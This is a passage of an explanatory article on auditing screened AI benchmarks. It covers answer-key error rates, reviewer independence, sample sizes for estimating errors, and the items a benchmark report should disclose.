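| Kimi K3 | 47.0% | 72.8% | 95.0 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0% | 64.9% | 82.8 | 75.3 |

The scores rose because the benchmark became smaller, and no model gave more correct answers. GPT-5.6-Sol lost about four correct answers and the others lost seven to eleven, so its lead over Fable 5 grew from 0.2 to 3.0 points. Differences between runs may explain part of the increase, but an audit that could remove only items that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed would be expected to widen its lead.

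For CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter physics, Ansari and colleagues reviewed every question regardless of how the model had done. They found errors in 30 and repaired 29. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 26 points there, less than Fable 5 (32) or Gemini 3.1 Pro (28). The set is small, but it shows no sign of the same advantage.

The 86 removed questions do not all have wrong answers, because the category includes ambiguous wording and missing assumptions. This may partly explain why the proportion is so much higher than in the audit by Yeadon and colleagues, who judged the answer key wrong or defective for 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam. The reviewers used by Ansari and colleagues saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which could have influenced them. Across the four benchmarks audited this way, pairs of reviewers disagreed on 29% of the questions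 they had both seen.

Reviewers are more independent when they can't see the key or the models' answers. For *MuseBench* (2026), a test of audiovisual art, two experts answered each of 320 questions without seeing the key, and a third resolved the disagreements. The two experts matched the key on 86.6% and 84.4% of the questions, but the third changed only 17 answers (5.3%). A single expert's disagreement with the key is therefore weak evidence of an error.

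The reviewer also shouldn't know why a question was chosen for the audit. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, describes an audit of the 20 questions that the fewest models solved and 20 that all 21 models solved. Auditing the easy questions can reveal wrong answer keys that the models' answers match. But the builders took the first 20 of the 31 easy questions by identification number, which followed the alphabetical order of the contributing laboratories. A random 20 would have represented the laboratories more fairly.

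### How many questions to check

If about 15% of the answer keys in a 2,500-question benchmark are wrong, experts would have to check a random sample of about 180 questions to estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points, or about 820 to estimate it to within 2. These figures assume 95% confidence and a sample size fixed in advance.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets an auditor stop checking labels once the estimated error rate is precise enough. The method allocates more checks to large, uncertain groups of labels, reserves some for random sampling, and uses weights to correct for the unequal chances of selection. To get within 2 points on ReImageNet, it needed a median of 1,394 checks, compared with 1,539 when the same procedure sampled at random. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, it needed 603 instead of 814. Even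 with this prioritizing, a precise error rate requires hundreds of expert checks.

Model reviewers are cheaper but can miss most of the errors. Guo had two models judge labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On ImageNet images selected by strict screens, the models caught 68% of the wrong labels. In the ImageNet-A sample, they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found.

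A screened benchmark can stay hard after cleaning. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that showed only the labeled class according to both human relabelings. Classifiers not used in the selection scored 22% before cleaning and 44% after. The cleaning rule was unusually strict and removed over 90% of the images, including many that were correctly labeled but showed several objects.

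### What outsiders can check

The Stanford AIMS lab has published question-by-question results for the exam by Phan and colleagues. With these, an outsider can find the questions that no system has solved, or measure how often two systems fail the same questions, without access to the models.

These comparisons are limited because most of the possible results are missing, so the systems' average scores are based on different questions. Two systems, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash, average exactly zero, although a closely related DeepSeek model scores 24%. Missing or faulty records seem a more likely explanation than a complete lack of ability. The highest-scoring entry is an ensemble, which combines answers from several models, so an auditor shouldn't count its agreement with those models as independent evidence.

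The main table also records only whether each answer was right or wrong, so it can't show whether several systems gave the same wrong answer, which an auditor would want to know first. The page shows some sample answers and their keys, but a reviewer has to get the questions from the original benchmark.

These results cover only questions that survived the screen, so they can't show what the screen removed, how a different screening model would have changed the exam, or how large the original models' handicap is. The organizers could let others check some of this without publishing any questions by releasing an anonymous log that lists each submission's grades from every screening model and the stage at which it left the process.

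A report on a screened benchmark should state:

- the size of the question pool, and whether authors saw the models' answers while writing;
- the share of the pool that survived the model screen, and the share that survived human review;
- the name and version of each screening model, with its tools and reasoning limits;
- the number of attempts each model made at each question;
- the grader used in the screen, and any different grader used for the final scores;
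- the threshold for keeping a question, including any exception for multiple-choice questions;
- the estimated error rate among the survivors, with the number of keys checked, how the auditors chose them, and whether reviewers saw the models' answers;
- the results with and without the screening models, including those models' scores on a fresh run.
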